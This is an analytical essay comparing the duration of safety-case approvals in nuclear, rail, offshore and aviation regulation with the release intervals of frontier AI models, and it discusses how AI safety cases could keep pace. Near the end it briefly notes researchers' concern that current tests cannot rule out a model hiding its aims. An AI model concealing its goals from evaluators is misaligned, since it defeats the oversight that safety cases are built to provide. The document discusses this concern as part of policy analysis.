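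Grouping similar vehicles, as SNCF did for its 132 types, would remove most of the repetition while keeping an outside assessment. EU-Rail estimates that approving one prototype for every 200 vehicles instead of every 20 would reduce the cost for the 10,000 vehicles to between €2 billion and €4 billion, a saving of about 43%. The assessor would still have to check that the vehicles in a group are alike in every way relevant to the change. For example, if one type has different wiring near the radio, a test on another type may miss interference with the first type's brakes.

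## Which stages take the time, and why

Most of the time goes into producing evidence and then answering questions about it. The completeness check and the final decision usually take weeks or a few months, but the work before and between them can take years. Regulators and applicants blame each other for much of that time, and some evidence supports each view.

### Preparing the case

A company cannot finish its safety case before settling the design. Rolls-Royce SMR's case has three tiers, with the claims in summary chapters at the top, fuller arguments below them, and the detailed evidence at the bottom. If an engineer moves a pipe, somebody has to check the affected calculations and then every document that relies on them. ONR reported in July 2024 that the company was developing the case alongside the design. This lets the safety analysis influence the design while changes are cheap,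 but it means more rewriting.

A claim that takes a few minutes to write can take years to support. Rolls-Royce SMR claims that building the plant from factory-made modules minimises risk during manufacture and assembly. ONR found that the company still had a lot of work to do to support its use of modules, including showing that the modules could withstand an earthquake and that staff could inspect and maintain them.

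Hazard analysis takes longer if engineers have to correct their method after they have applied it. ONR (2024) describes an example from the assessment of the UK EPR, the reactor now under construction at Hinkley Point C. Designers rank equipment by its importance to safety, and the rank determines the standards for making, testing and maintaining it. ONR found that the method EDF and AREVA had used ranked some systems too low. The companies revised the method and applied it again across the plant. Most equipment stayed as it was, but they had to check all of it to find the systems that needed changing, such as the cooling for the spent fuel pond.

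Test evidence can't be gathered until there is something to test. In aviation, the final tests need an aircraft that can fly. In nuclear, ONR expected more than compliance with the design code for the reactor pressure vessel, because nothing could contain the consequences if it failed. EDF and AREVA had to test how well the metal resisted fracture, analyse what size of defect it could tolerate, and show that inspection techniques could reliably find such defects.

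How long independent checking takes depends partly on when a checking body is free. In rail, these checks take up most of the time in a typical retrofit. CER says the shortage of capacity also raises prices, and that some development ideas never go ahead as a result. UNIFE complains that manufacturers have to issue new versions of documents for purely administrative reasons, which adds nothing to the check.

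Writing is harder to time because it overlaps with the other stages. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025), the report of the British government's nuclear taskforce, concludes that nuclear safety cases have become longer and more technical. Reviewers at several levels repeat each other's technical checks, and companies outsource much of the work to consultants who have little incentive to keep it simple. John Fingleton, the economist who led the taskforce, wants companies to write shorter cases that their own staff can use.

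### How much time the safety case adds

A company would do much of this work even if no regulator asked for it:

| Work | What would happen without a safety case |
| --- | --- |
| Designing the product and testing that it works | The company would still do it |
| Analysing hazards | The company would do some of it to protect its staff and its investment |
| Writing the argument, paying for formal checks, answering the regulator | Most of it would disappear |
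| Changing the design because of the analysis or the regulator | Some changes would disappear, and others would come later, perhaps after an accident |

For the first British offshore safety cases, about 14% of the spending went on preparing the cases and about 80% on remedial work. These figures are a rough guide, since shares of cost may differ from shares of time. The installations also already existed, so the paperwork would probably be a smaller share of the total for a new platform.

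Safety work delays a project only if the project has to wait for it. Suppose the engineering takes 40 months and the work done purely for the safety case takes 18. If 15 of those 18 months run alongside the engineering, the safety case adds three months to the project. If the company starts the safety case work only when the engineering is finished, the project takes 18 months longer.

Design changes are the hardest part to attribute to a cause. In January 2024 the company building Hinkley Point C said it had made 7,000 design changes to meet British regulations. ONR investigated and could not identify all of them. It believes about 5,000 date from the basic design phase, from 2014 to 2018, and 2,000 from the detailed design that followed. The company classed only 7% of the detailed-phase changes as "significant", a category that also includes expensive changes with no safety purpose. Many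 changes came from experience with other EPRs or from the site itself. EDF and AREVA proposed 82 design changes during GDA.

But a few changes can still take a lot of time. One change added a backup control system that uses no software. ONR had objected that all the original control and safety systems were software-based and that the two technologies had a common origin, so the same error could disable both. Regulators in several other countries reached similar views about the original design. According to Fingleton, designing the backup took more than ten years. The backup needed 76 more equipment cabinets for each reactor, and the extra air conditioning contributed to two more floors in the buildings that house the safety equipment.

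ONR considers the changes proportionate but accepts that they took more effort than EDF and AREVA had expected. ONR was judging its own work, and nobody has published a breakdown of the 5,000 earlier changes. Regulation almost certainly did not cause all 7,000 changes, but it caused more work than the figure of 82 suggests.

### Drafting documents with AI

Fingleton expects AI to simplify safety cases and reduce delays, and recommends a programme funded jointly by government and industry to speed up its use. The chapter on innovation gives no measured saving in drafting time. It cites a possible saving of more than £100 million from an AI vision system at Sellafield, Britain's largest nuclear site, but that system helps with decommissioning. CER suggests using AI to check that rail applications are complete and plausible, but also gives no measured benefit.

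Faster drafting would shorten only the writing part of preparation. If preparation takes 30 months, including six spent only on writing, using AI to halve the writing time would save three months, or 10%. Engineers would still have to run the tests and check that the text matched the design.

AI could even slow the assessment if it led companies to submit more text. Its larger benefit may be finding gaps and contradictions before the regulator does, so that companies can fix them and have fewer questions to answer later.

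### The completeness check and the UK EPR in 2008

The regulator first checks whether it has enough information to begin its assessment. EU rail rules allow one month for this check, and HSE's offshore timetable allows about two weeks. A failed check can add much more time, because the company then has to produce the missing information.

The submission for the UK EPR lacked information the regulators needed. In January 2007 the Environment Agency had published a list of the information it required, and EDF and AREVA made their submission that August. On 1 February 2008 the regulators raised a Regulatory Issue, the most serious type of formal concern in GDA. In a letter from the Joint Programme Office, which the nuclear and environmental regulators shared, they said the missing information would prevent the design from moving to the next step (*Generic Design Assessment*, 2008).

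The attached schedule had 17 headings. EDF and AREVA had provided nothing under some of them, for example on how emissions would vary from month to month. The Agency needed those figures to assess short peaks and to compare the design with operating power stations. The companies had given only an overview under others. For example, they had described how they would treat waste, but had not compared the options to show that they had chosen the best available techniques. They also had to give more detail on the composition of the waste, so that the Agency could judge whether the plans for storage and disposal were suitable.

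The regulators asked for a commitment and a timetable by 15 February, and for all the information by the end of December 2008. They were willing to start the detailed assessment based on the commitment, so the issue did not necessarily delay the project by 11 months. They also suggested that the companies send each part as soon as it was ready, to avoid delaying the public consultation.

The regulators said they knew of no fundamental concern with the reactor design. Comparing the submission with the published list would have shown which headings had no information under them. CER wants AI to do this kind of check. The companies would have found it harder to judge how much detail was enough, because GDA was new and no company had completed one.

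Inexperience can cause similar problems before the technical assessment begins. ONR (2024) reports that it was initially concerned about whether Holtec, the company developing the SMR-300, could complete Step 1. Holtec completed it after ONR extended the step, held more meetings on several topics and received revised documents. Step 1 involved more than 100 meetings and other exchanges for just over 20 submissions, but still took only about ten months from the start date on ONR's list.

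In British rail, applications often lack an exemption from a technical standard that the applicant should have obtained earlier. ORR cannot grant the exemption, so the applicant has to get it from the Department for Transport or the Rail Safety and Standards Board, which takes much longer than ORR's four-week target. Some applicants have planned to open a station or start using a train when the four weeks end, so a missing exemption can leave the station closed or the train idle.

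### Questions, answers and rework

Once a submission passes the completeness check, specialists read a sample of it and ask questions. ONR's *Summary of the Step 4 Assessment of the UK HPR1000 Reactor* (2022) gives unusually full counts for this stage. The reactor is a Chinese design that a partnership including EDF took through GDA.

| | Whole assessment | Step 4 | Step 4's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
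| Months | 61 | 24 | 39% |
| Queries from ONR | 1,681 | 1,098 | 65% |
| Observations from ONR | 56 | 26 | 46% |
| Technical meetings | More than 900 | 656 | 73% |

A query is a request for clarification or more information and does not necessarily mean anything is wrong. An observation means the regulator has found a possible shortfall that the company must do new work to resolve. The two regulators raised 1,774 queries and 60 observations, including the Environment Agency's. Neither raised an issue of the most serious kind.

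During Step 4, ONR sent about 48 queries a month, and the company submitted more than 3,400 documents, about 150 a month, to a team of just over 40 inspectors. ONR hired outside specialists where it lacked staff or tools, under 26 contracts worth about £9.3 million.

ONR made more than half of its observations before Step 4, which suggests that the earlier steps succeeded in finding serious problems early. The company still received 26 observations in the final two years. ONR had also given the company its inspectors' assessment plans for Step 4, which named the subjects each inspector would examine, so the company had some warning of ONR's questions.

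ONR's *UK HPR1000 Regulatory Observations and Resolution Plans* lists some observations about the reactor, such as "Diverse Actuation System Design Shortfalls", and others about the safety case itself, such as "Development of a Suitable and Sufficient Safety Case". Fixing a design shortfall can mean changing equipment and repeating the analysis, whereas a gap in the case may need only a better explanation. Most of the offshore questions that HSE sampled in the 1990s needed only a clearer argument or more information.

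Problems that involve several specialisms can take longer because several inspectors have to agree. Ventilation, for example, had proved difficult in earlier GDAs. For the UK HPR1000, ONR identified 22 such topics and gave each a technical lead and a sponsor to settle disagreements between inspectors.

The assessment led to 95 design modifications. The regulators had closed every observation by the end of November 2021, and ONR issued its confirmation about ten weeks later. ONR shortened the assessment by leaving 243 findings for the future operator to resolve during detailed design and work on the site.

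### Why fewer rounds can save more than faster reading

A simple model of the assessment is:

Assessment time = completeness check + (rounds of questions × days per round) + decision

All the numbers in this example are illustrative. The completeness check takes 30 days and the decision another 30. In each of the four rounds of questions, the regulator spends 20 days reading and writing questions, and the company spends 40 days answering them.

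| Scenario | Check | Rounds | Days per round | Decision | Total days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 30 | 4 | 60 | 30 | 300 |
| Regulator works twice as fast | 30 | 4 | 50 | 30 | 260 |
| One round fewer | 30 | 3 | 60 | 30 | 240 |
| One round fewer, but each answer takes ten days longer | 30 | 3 | 70 | 30 | 270 |
| Two rounds fewer | 30 | 2 | 60 | 30 | 180 |

Doubling the regulator's speed saves 40 days, while avoiding one round saves 60. Faster reading shortens only the regulator's part of each round, but avoiding a round also removes the company's 40 days. To save 60 days by reading faster, the regulator would have to cut its time per round from 20 days to five. Taking longer over answers can also save time overall. In the fourth scenario, the company spends ten more days on each answer but finishes 30 days earlier than in the starting case, because the better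 answers make one round unnecessary.

The result is different when the regulator is very short of staff. If the regulator took 50 of the 60 days in each round, halving its time would save 100 days over four rounds, while avoiding one round would save only 60. An applicant should find out whether it or the regulator takes up most of each round before deciding what to fix.

The model includes only one chain of questions, but a real assessment has many running at once, and the slowest determines when it ends. The UK HPR1000 assessment covered 21 technical disciplines. If each had a 10% chance of needing an extra round, independently of the others, the chance of at least one needing it would be 1 − 0.9²¹, or about 89%. Halving the risk in each discipline would still leave a 66% chance. In practice the disciplines affect one another, so these figures are only a guide, but they help explain why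 large assessments overrun even when most of the work goes well.

This is also why the total number of queries is a poor measure of delay. A company could answer 1,000 easy queries without affecting the end date, then wait six months because of a single hard query.

### Coordination between authorities and public comment

When two authorities have powers over the same work, a company can satisfy one and still have to stop for the other. Fingleton describes asbestos removal at Winfrith, a former reactor site in southern England. After four years of work, a change of regulators led to the withdrawal of the approved plan. The site operator then had to obtain its own asbestos licence, although its contractor already had one. This took 12 months, cost about £4 million plus £4.5 million for postponing the next phase, and did not change how the contractor did the work.

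Regulators can save time by cooperating, but arranging to do so can take a year or more. ONR told Fingleton's taskforce that it took two years to get an export licence to work with the American nuclear regulator, and more than 12 months to get one for the Canadian regulator. Companies that hope to benefit from a foreign review may therefore want to check early whether the regulators can already exchange documents.

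Fingleton wants one regulator to take the lead whenever several are involved. At Sellafield, senior staff from six organisations, including the regulators, have met every quarter since 2014 to remove obstacles to urgent clean-up work, and Fingleton credits these meetings with real progress. Similar groups have worked less well at other sites, possibly because the work there was less urgent. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK overhauls nuclear regulation*, the government said it would immediately put one lead regulator in place for nuclear projects.

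Public comment adds little time if it happens during the technical assessment. The Environment Agency consulted on the UK HPR1000 for 12 weeks, from 11 January to 4 April 2021, according to the project's web page *Step 4*. The technical work continued for months afterwards. The agency aimed to finish in early 2022, after considering the responses (Environment Agency, 2021), and did so that February.

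A consultation near the end is more likely to cause delay. If the technical work on the Rolls-Royce SMR finishes before its consultation starts in February 2027, the consultation period of about 12 weeks and the time to consider the responses will add directly to the total time. The nuclear regulators are reviewing how they consult the public, partly to make the process more efficient.

### Testing the explanations for delay

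The known causes of delay vary a good deal between the industries:

| Industry | Case | Main cause | Time involved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear | UK EPR, 2008 | Missing information | Up to 11 months to supply it |
| Nuclear | Winfrith asbestos removal | Overlapping authorities | 12 months |
| Nuclear | Sizewell C site licence | Land and ownership | About two years |
| Offshore | First British safety cases | Probably a queue for assessment | Median of 16 to 24 months to acceptance |
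| Rail | EU-Rail's locomotive radio example | Late demand for a report | More than six months |
| Aviation | Boeing 787 | Development and production problems | Three years |
| Aviation | Airbus A350 fuel tanks | The rule had to be written first | Nearly seven months, alongside other work |

These cases are on record because something went wrong or somebody investigated, so they do not show how common each cause is. But slow reading by the regulator does not seem to have been the main problem in any of them.

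Regulators say that unstable designs, late documents and inexperienced applicants cause delay. The UK EPR and SMR-300 cases support this explanation, as do the British offshore cases that arrived with pages missing. Most of this evidence comes from the regulators' own records, although the UK EPR letter is more convincing than a general complaint because it lists each gap.

Disputes can arise even when a design is stable. The UK ABWR had a proven design, with its spent fuel pool on the operating deck, as is standard for boiling water reactors. Fingleton reports that some ONR inspectors objected, citing a 30-centimetre lift limit at Sizewell B, a different type of reactor. One alternative would have needed a 230-metre ramp. ONR eventually accepted the original design, after the challenge had taken considerable time and money.

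The assessment still finished on schedule, so the dispute may have cost a lot of staff time without moving the end date.

Applicants blame late requests, duplicated checks and a shortage of assessors. Winfrith is strong evidence of duplication, because the extra licence did not change the work. The evidence on late requests is weaker. EU-Rail's radio case is a clear example, but UNIFE does not say in its complaint how often authorities ask for documents late, or how often the applicant should have supplied them at the start.

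The shortage of qualified people affects both the companies that prepare safety cases and the regulators that assess them. Fingleton says the British nuclear industry employs about 96,000 people and will need about 120,000 by the early 2030s. It has to recruit about 40,000 over five years, allowing for those who leave or retire, and safety case specialists are among those in critically short supply. Some regulators, including the Environment Agency, often pay too little to attract and keep the experts they need. Fingleton also argues that inexperienced staff make more cautious decisions, which would increase the number of questions as well as the time taken to answer them.

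**Excessive caution by applicants.** According to Fingleton, companies often do more than the regulator requires because they expect arguing to take longer. Neither side emphasises this cause. One company told the taskforce that it had rejected modular manufacturing, which could have saved substantial time and money, partly because it thought the regulator would not like it, but the regulator said nobody had asked it.

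Challenging a regulator's requirement can save time and money. The Atomic Weapons Establishment, which makes Britain's nuclear warheads, saved about nine months and £94 million by successfully arguing for less demanding earthquake protection in a new building. This is only one case, and Fingleton gives no figures for companies that challenged a regulator and lost. A company with little money may be right to accept an unnecessary requirement if it cannot afford the delay of a failed challenge.

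Fingleton's review is a limited test of these explanations. The prime minister had asked the taskforce for radical reforms, so it had a reason to look for problems. Its case studies are hard to check because the report does not cite the individual submissions behind them, so that people could speak openly. The UK Government accepted all 47 recommendations in principle, but that was a political decision and does not show that the diagnosis is right.

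The best-documented cause of delay is missing information on the applicants' side and overlapping powers on the regulators' side. We can't tell from these cases which side causes more delay in total, because they do not separate the days spent waiting for the company from the days spent waiting for the regulator. Regulators could record both for each formal question and publish the totals when an assessment ends. Future applicants would then know whether to pay for better answers or for more assessors.

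## Comparing these durations with the interval between AI model releases

Over the past year, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a new flagship model about every ten weeks. Britain's assessment of the UK ABWR reactor design took 24 times as long as that interval, while its rail regulator aims to reach a decision on a new train in less than half the interval. Whether these industries are a useful baseline for AI depends on which parts of their work an AI safety case would have to repeat.

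### Calculating the release interval

A flagship here means the most capable model that a developer offers to customers generally, as described by the developer at release. This excludes cheaper models and those available only to selected organisations, such as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic offered by invitation in April 2026.

The release dates for Claude models come from Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). The date for GPT-5.5 comes from OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), and the dates for the next two models come from OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026). *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) gives 17 November as the date for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes as the company's new frontier model.

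| Developer | Flagship | Release date | Days since the previous one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | – |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 73 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April 2026 | 70 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May 2026 | 42 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 12 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | 84 |
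| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | 69 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | – |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July 2026 | 77 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 56 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November 2026 | 75 |

The nine intervals, from shortest to longest, are 12, 42, 56, 69, 70, 73, 75, 77 and 84 days. The median is 70 days. The mean is lower, at 62 days, because of the 12-day interval between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.

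The OpenAI dates in the table start in April. 9to5Mac reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, and GPT-5.4 came between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. Adding the two intervals between these releases would leave the median between 69 and 71 days, whatever the exact dates.

The definition of a flagship affects the median more. The table leaves out Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 because Fable was Anthropic's top line by then. But Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* shows Opus 5.5 ahead of Fable 5.1 on nearly every benchmark, so Opus 5.5 arguably counts as a flagship too. Including both Opus models would cut the median to 48 days.

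Counting only new generations makes the interval much longer. Anthropic took 383 days to go from Claude 4 to Fable 5, and OpenAI took 392 days to go from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, both about 13 months.

### Industry durations in release intervals

Dividing an industry duration by one of these intervals gives the number of intervals that fit within it. The UK ABWR's 56 months are about 1,700 days, or about 24 intervals of 70 days. The last column uses 388 days, the average interval for a new generation.

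| Kind of approval | Example | Duration | In flagship intervals | In generation intervals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New design | Boeing 787, from first application | 101 months, measured | 44 | 7.9 |
| New design | UK ABWR, full design assessment | 56 months, measured | 24 | 4.4 |
| New design | Kemmerer reactor, construction permit | 22 months, measured | 9.6 | 1.7 |
| New design | British production platform | Six months, notice period | 2.6 | 0.5 |
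| Change | Boeing 737 MAX | 62 months, measured | 27 | 4.9 |
| Change | Hermes 2, sharing much of Hermes 1's design | 10 months, measured | 4.3 | 0.8 |
| Change | Material change to a British platform | Three months, notice period | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| Change | Revised Australian safety case, first response | 30 days, deadline | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Final decision | New train type, EU | Five months, deadline | 2.2 | 0.4 |
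| Final decision | New train, Britain | Four weeks, service target | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The longest duration in the table is about 110 times the shortest, so saying that safety cases take some multiple of the interval between AI model releases means little without specifying which approval.

The ratio also gives the number of cases open at once. A developer that starts a six-month case every 70 days has two or three under way at any time. If each case took as long as the UK ABWR's, the developer would have 24.

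That makes a rough staffing estimate possible. A developer that releases a flagship model every 70 days releases about 5.2 a year. If each took 91 inspector-years to assess, as the UK ABWR took ONR, the developer's models would need about 470 full-time inspectors. If each took less than one inspector-year, as Britain's first offshore cases did, five would be enough. The number for AI is probably somewhere in this very wide range.

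### The argument that safety cases cannot keep pace

The argument's three premises are that thorough safety cases take years, that developers replace their models within months, and that each new model needs a new case. If all three hold, a developer either waits for approval of a model that is already out of date or gets quick approval from assessors who have not examined the model properly.

Thorough safety cases for reactors and airliners take years, but much of that time goes into physical design, construction and testing. Boeing spent 81 of the 787's 101 months getting to the first flight. AI developers can also run many more tests in parallel. The 787's test programme took 4,645 flight hours, and a thousand copies of a model could complete that many hours of testing in under five hours.

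However, running more copies does not shorten a single long test. Anthropic says Fable 5.2 can work on engineering problems for days and coordinate more than a thousand other AI agents. Testing it on one such job takes days, and then somebody has to work out what the agents did.

In 2025 and 2026, developers mostly gave outside testers between three working days and three weeks, according to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list compiled with AI and spot-checked. These periods show how long developers allowed, so they are not good evidence that a thorough safety case would be quick. One tester, Apollo Research, declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because developing the necessary experiments would have taken too long.

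Amerada Hess's offshore case from the early 1990s may be the closest industrial match for writing a case about a finished model, because the vessel already existed. The case took about a year to prepare, or five flagship intervals. It was one of the first of its kind, so later cases should have been quicker. Still, it isn't clear that a case involving no physical work could be prepared in ten weeks, roughly one interval.

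Developers replace their flagship models within months, but the old ones stay in use for longer. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4 after about 13 months and Opus 4.1 after exactly a year, so a safety case accepted six months after release would still cover about half of such a model's life. Britain similarly let existing offshore installations keep operating for two years while HSE assessed their safety cases. But accepting a case after release is little help if the harm could come in the first week, for example from a model that is very good at breaking into computer systems.

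If approval has to come before release, a long review delays every model but doesn't necessarily make releases less frequent. Suppose a developer finishes models on days 0, 70 and 140, and each review takes 150 days. The models come out on days 150, 220 and 290, still 70 days apart. The newest public model is about two models behind the developer's newest, but no model is overtaken by a newer release while it waits, because its successor has to wait as well.

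This only works if the assessors can review three cases at once. If they could review only one at a time, they would approve two models in the first year while the developer finished six. It also works much better if competitors have to wait too. So whether approval would come too late depends more on the number of assessors and on competition than on how long one review takes.

The most important premise is that each new model needs a new case, because a developer that could reuse most of its last case could use the faster routes in the table.

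### Whether a new model is a small change

Version numbers are a poor guide to how much a model has changed, and the same release can bring a much larger change for some purposes than for others. Fable 5.2 came out 69 days after Fable 5.1 and looks like a minor update. Anthropic reports that the score on the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often AI completes real freelance projects to a professional standard, rose from 17.9% to 41.3%. On AA-Briefcase, another test of knowledge work, the score rose only from 61.5% to 66.1%.

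A safety case might have argued that Fable 5.1 could not carry out some harmful kind of project because this would take a score of at least 30%, a threshold invented here for illustration. Fable 5.1 scored 12 points below that threshold, but Fable 5.2 scored 11 points above it, so the same argument would fail for Fable 5.2. The developer would need a different argument, for example that its safeguards stop people from using the ability, and different evidence to support it.

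A release can also change the level of risk by the developer's own standards. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 56 days after its previous flagship. Android Authority's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that it was the company's first model to reach its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity.

Developers also change models between releases. On 25 September 2026, three days after launching GPT-6 Sol, OpenAI fixed a bug that had weakened the model's understanding of images. It recommended that customers whose work involved images rerun their evaluations. A safety case that relied on image tests would have needed those tests rerun too. An offshore operator would have to decide whether such a fix was a material change, but AI has no settled rule for deciding this.

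*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a safety case with margins for later changes to the model. One margin covers a year of expected improvement from better prompting and from the software around the model. Another covers additional training, up to 10% of the computing power used in the original training run. Once a developer has used up these margins, it must prepare a new case. If each update added 4%, the third would bring the total to 12% and trigger a new case, even though no single update exceeded the margin. Australia's rule on accumulated changes to offshore platforms has the same purpose.

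Computing power is only a proxy for what a model can do, so a rule like this would work better with a second trigger based on test results. A release that stayed within both limits could reasonably count as a small change.

Some evidence should carry over between releases even when capabilities jump. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 have the same capabilities, but Anthropic offers Mythos only to verified organisations. One set of capability tests could support a safety case for each model, with separate arguments about users and safeguards.

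Links between models can also create extra work. In most Claude applications, questions flagged by Fable 5.2's cybersecurity safeguards go to Opus 4.8, and questions flagged by its biology safeguards go to Opus 5. A safety case for Fable 5.2 would have to cover how those two older models respond, and Anthropic would have to reopen that part of the case when it retired either model.

### Why the quick decisions are quick

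The four-week rail decision is a weaker precedent for AI than it appears, because independent bodies have already checked the train by then and ORR has often seen most of the evidence in draft. ORR's staff also know what a good application looks like.

Buhl and colleagues wrote in 2024 that methods for frontier AI safety cases were at an early stage and that developers and regulators still had to build the capacity to review them. They recommended that governments support a market of third-party reviewers.

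Researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute have since published templates and outline cases for particular risks. But Feakins and colleagues, whose background is in safety engineering, still find basic faults in this kind of work. In one published example, the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" rests directly on evidence, with no argument explaining why that evidence is enough. An assessor would have to ask for the missing reasoning, which would add another round of questions.

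Settled standards would make decisions faster but less flexible, which is why Feakins and colleagues object to a proposal to turn safety case arguments into hard standards. An AI regulator could standardise well-understood parts, such as how to run and report a capability test, and leave the rest to argument. That would speed up some of the review, though probably not the work on the hardest questions.

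A quick review also needs a design that doesn't change during the assessment. AI developers often give outside testers an earlier version of the model than the one they release. An assessor then has to judge whether the results still apply, much as ONR does when a reactor design changes during assessment. Freezing the model during the final tests would avoid this but would delay the release.

### Starting the case before training

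Feakins and colleagues think the safety case starts too late in much of the AI literature, where it serves to justify releasing a finished model. Safety engineers expect it to begin before development and to influence the design. They point out that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions made throughout its development, and that firing birds into it is only one of many checks. For AI, the early decisions might include changing the training to limit what a model can do with biological or chemical weapons, or considering the risks of an architecture that hides the model's reasoning before deciding to build it.

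Starting a safety case before training ends could also shorten the wait for release. In a hypothetical example, preparing a case takes 120 days and reviewing it takes 28. A developer that starts when training ends can release the model 148 days later. If the developer does the first 100 days of preparation during training, the wait falls to 48 days, which is less than the interval between flagship releases.

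A developer can analyse hazards, structure the safety argument and do some of the work on safeguards before the model is finished. Capability tests on early versions give useful warnings, but the developer has to repeat the important ones on the finished model, which limits how much time an early start saves.

Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whose criticism Feakins and colleagues discuss, argues that writing a safety case has bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a safety case is supposed to involve collecting evidence about risks throughout development. They are right about good practice, but a fixed release date makes Greenblatt's worry more serious. A team with ten weeks and a launch already scheduled has a strong incentive to look for evidence that the model is safe, the failing that the Nimrod review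 criticised.

More time may not be enough either. In 2024, Buhl and colleagues suggested that safety cases for the models of that time could argue that the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and said that nobody yet knew how to assure the safety of much more capable ones. That argument no longer works for some risks. Anthropic says that people could misuse Fable 5.2 to mount wide-reaching cyberattacks or build dangerous biological weapons. A safety case for Fable 5.2 has to show that its safeguards work, which is harder because attackers keep looking for ways around them.

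Some AI safety researchers doubt that developers could make a convincing safety case for much more powerful systems within the next few years, largely because current tests cannot rule out that a model is hiding its aims. If they are right, the necessary methods do not yet exist, and longer reviews would help only if researchers used the time to develop them.

### Slowing releases to fit the review

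The argument about pace treats the release interval as fixed, but developers choose it. If every flagship needs a review before release, the shortest interval they can sustain is:

Release interval = review time / number of cases the assessors can handle at once

If each review took six months and the assessors handled one case at a time, a developer could release a flagship every 183 days, or about two a year. The interval would fall to about 91 days if the assessors could handle two cases at once, and to 61 days with three, in which case the developer would not have to slow down. If each review took as long as the UK ABWR's and the assessors handled one case at a time, the developer could release a flagship only every four years and eight months.

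AI developers are already publicly discussing how fast they develop models. OpenAI published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* on 18 August 2026, 16 days before it released GPT-6 Astra.

Releasing models less often has drawbacks. A company that does it alone may lose customers to competitors that don't, so a rule or agreement covering all the leading developers would be much easier to sustain. Users would wait longer for improvements, including safety improvements, so corrections would need a faster route. If research continued at the same speed, each release would also contain more change. A flagship released every six months would combine between two and three of today's steps, and less of the previous safety case would still apply.

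Releasing a model in stages is an easier way to gain time. A developer could first make a narrower safety case for release to a small group of vetted users and extend it later. Anthropic offered Mythos Preview by invitation 63 days before it released Fable 5 to everyone. The two are different models, but a gap that long would leave time for a four-week review of the wider release.

Another option is to reserve the full review for new generations and give the releases in between a review of a few weeks. A six-month review would take up less than half of the 13 months between generations. The weakness is that somebody has to notice when an intermediate release is more than a small change, since Fable 5.2 would have qualified for the short review on its version number alone.
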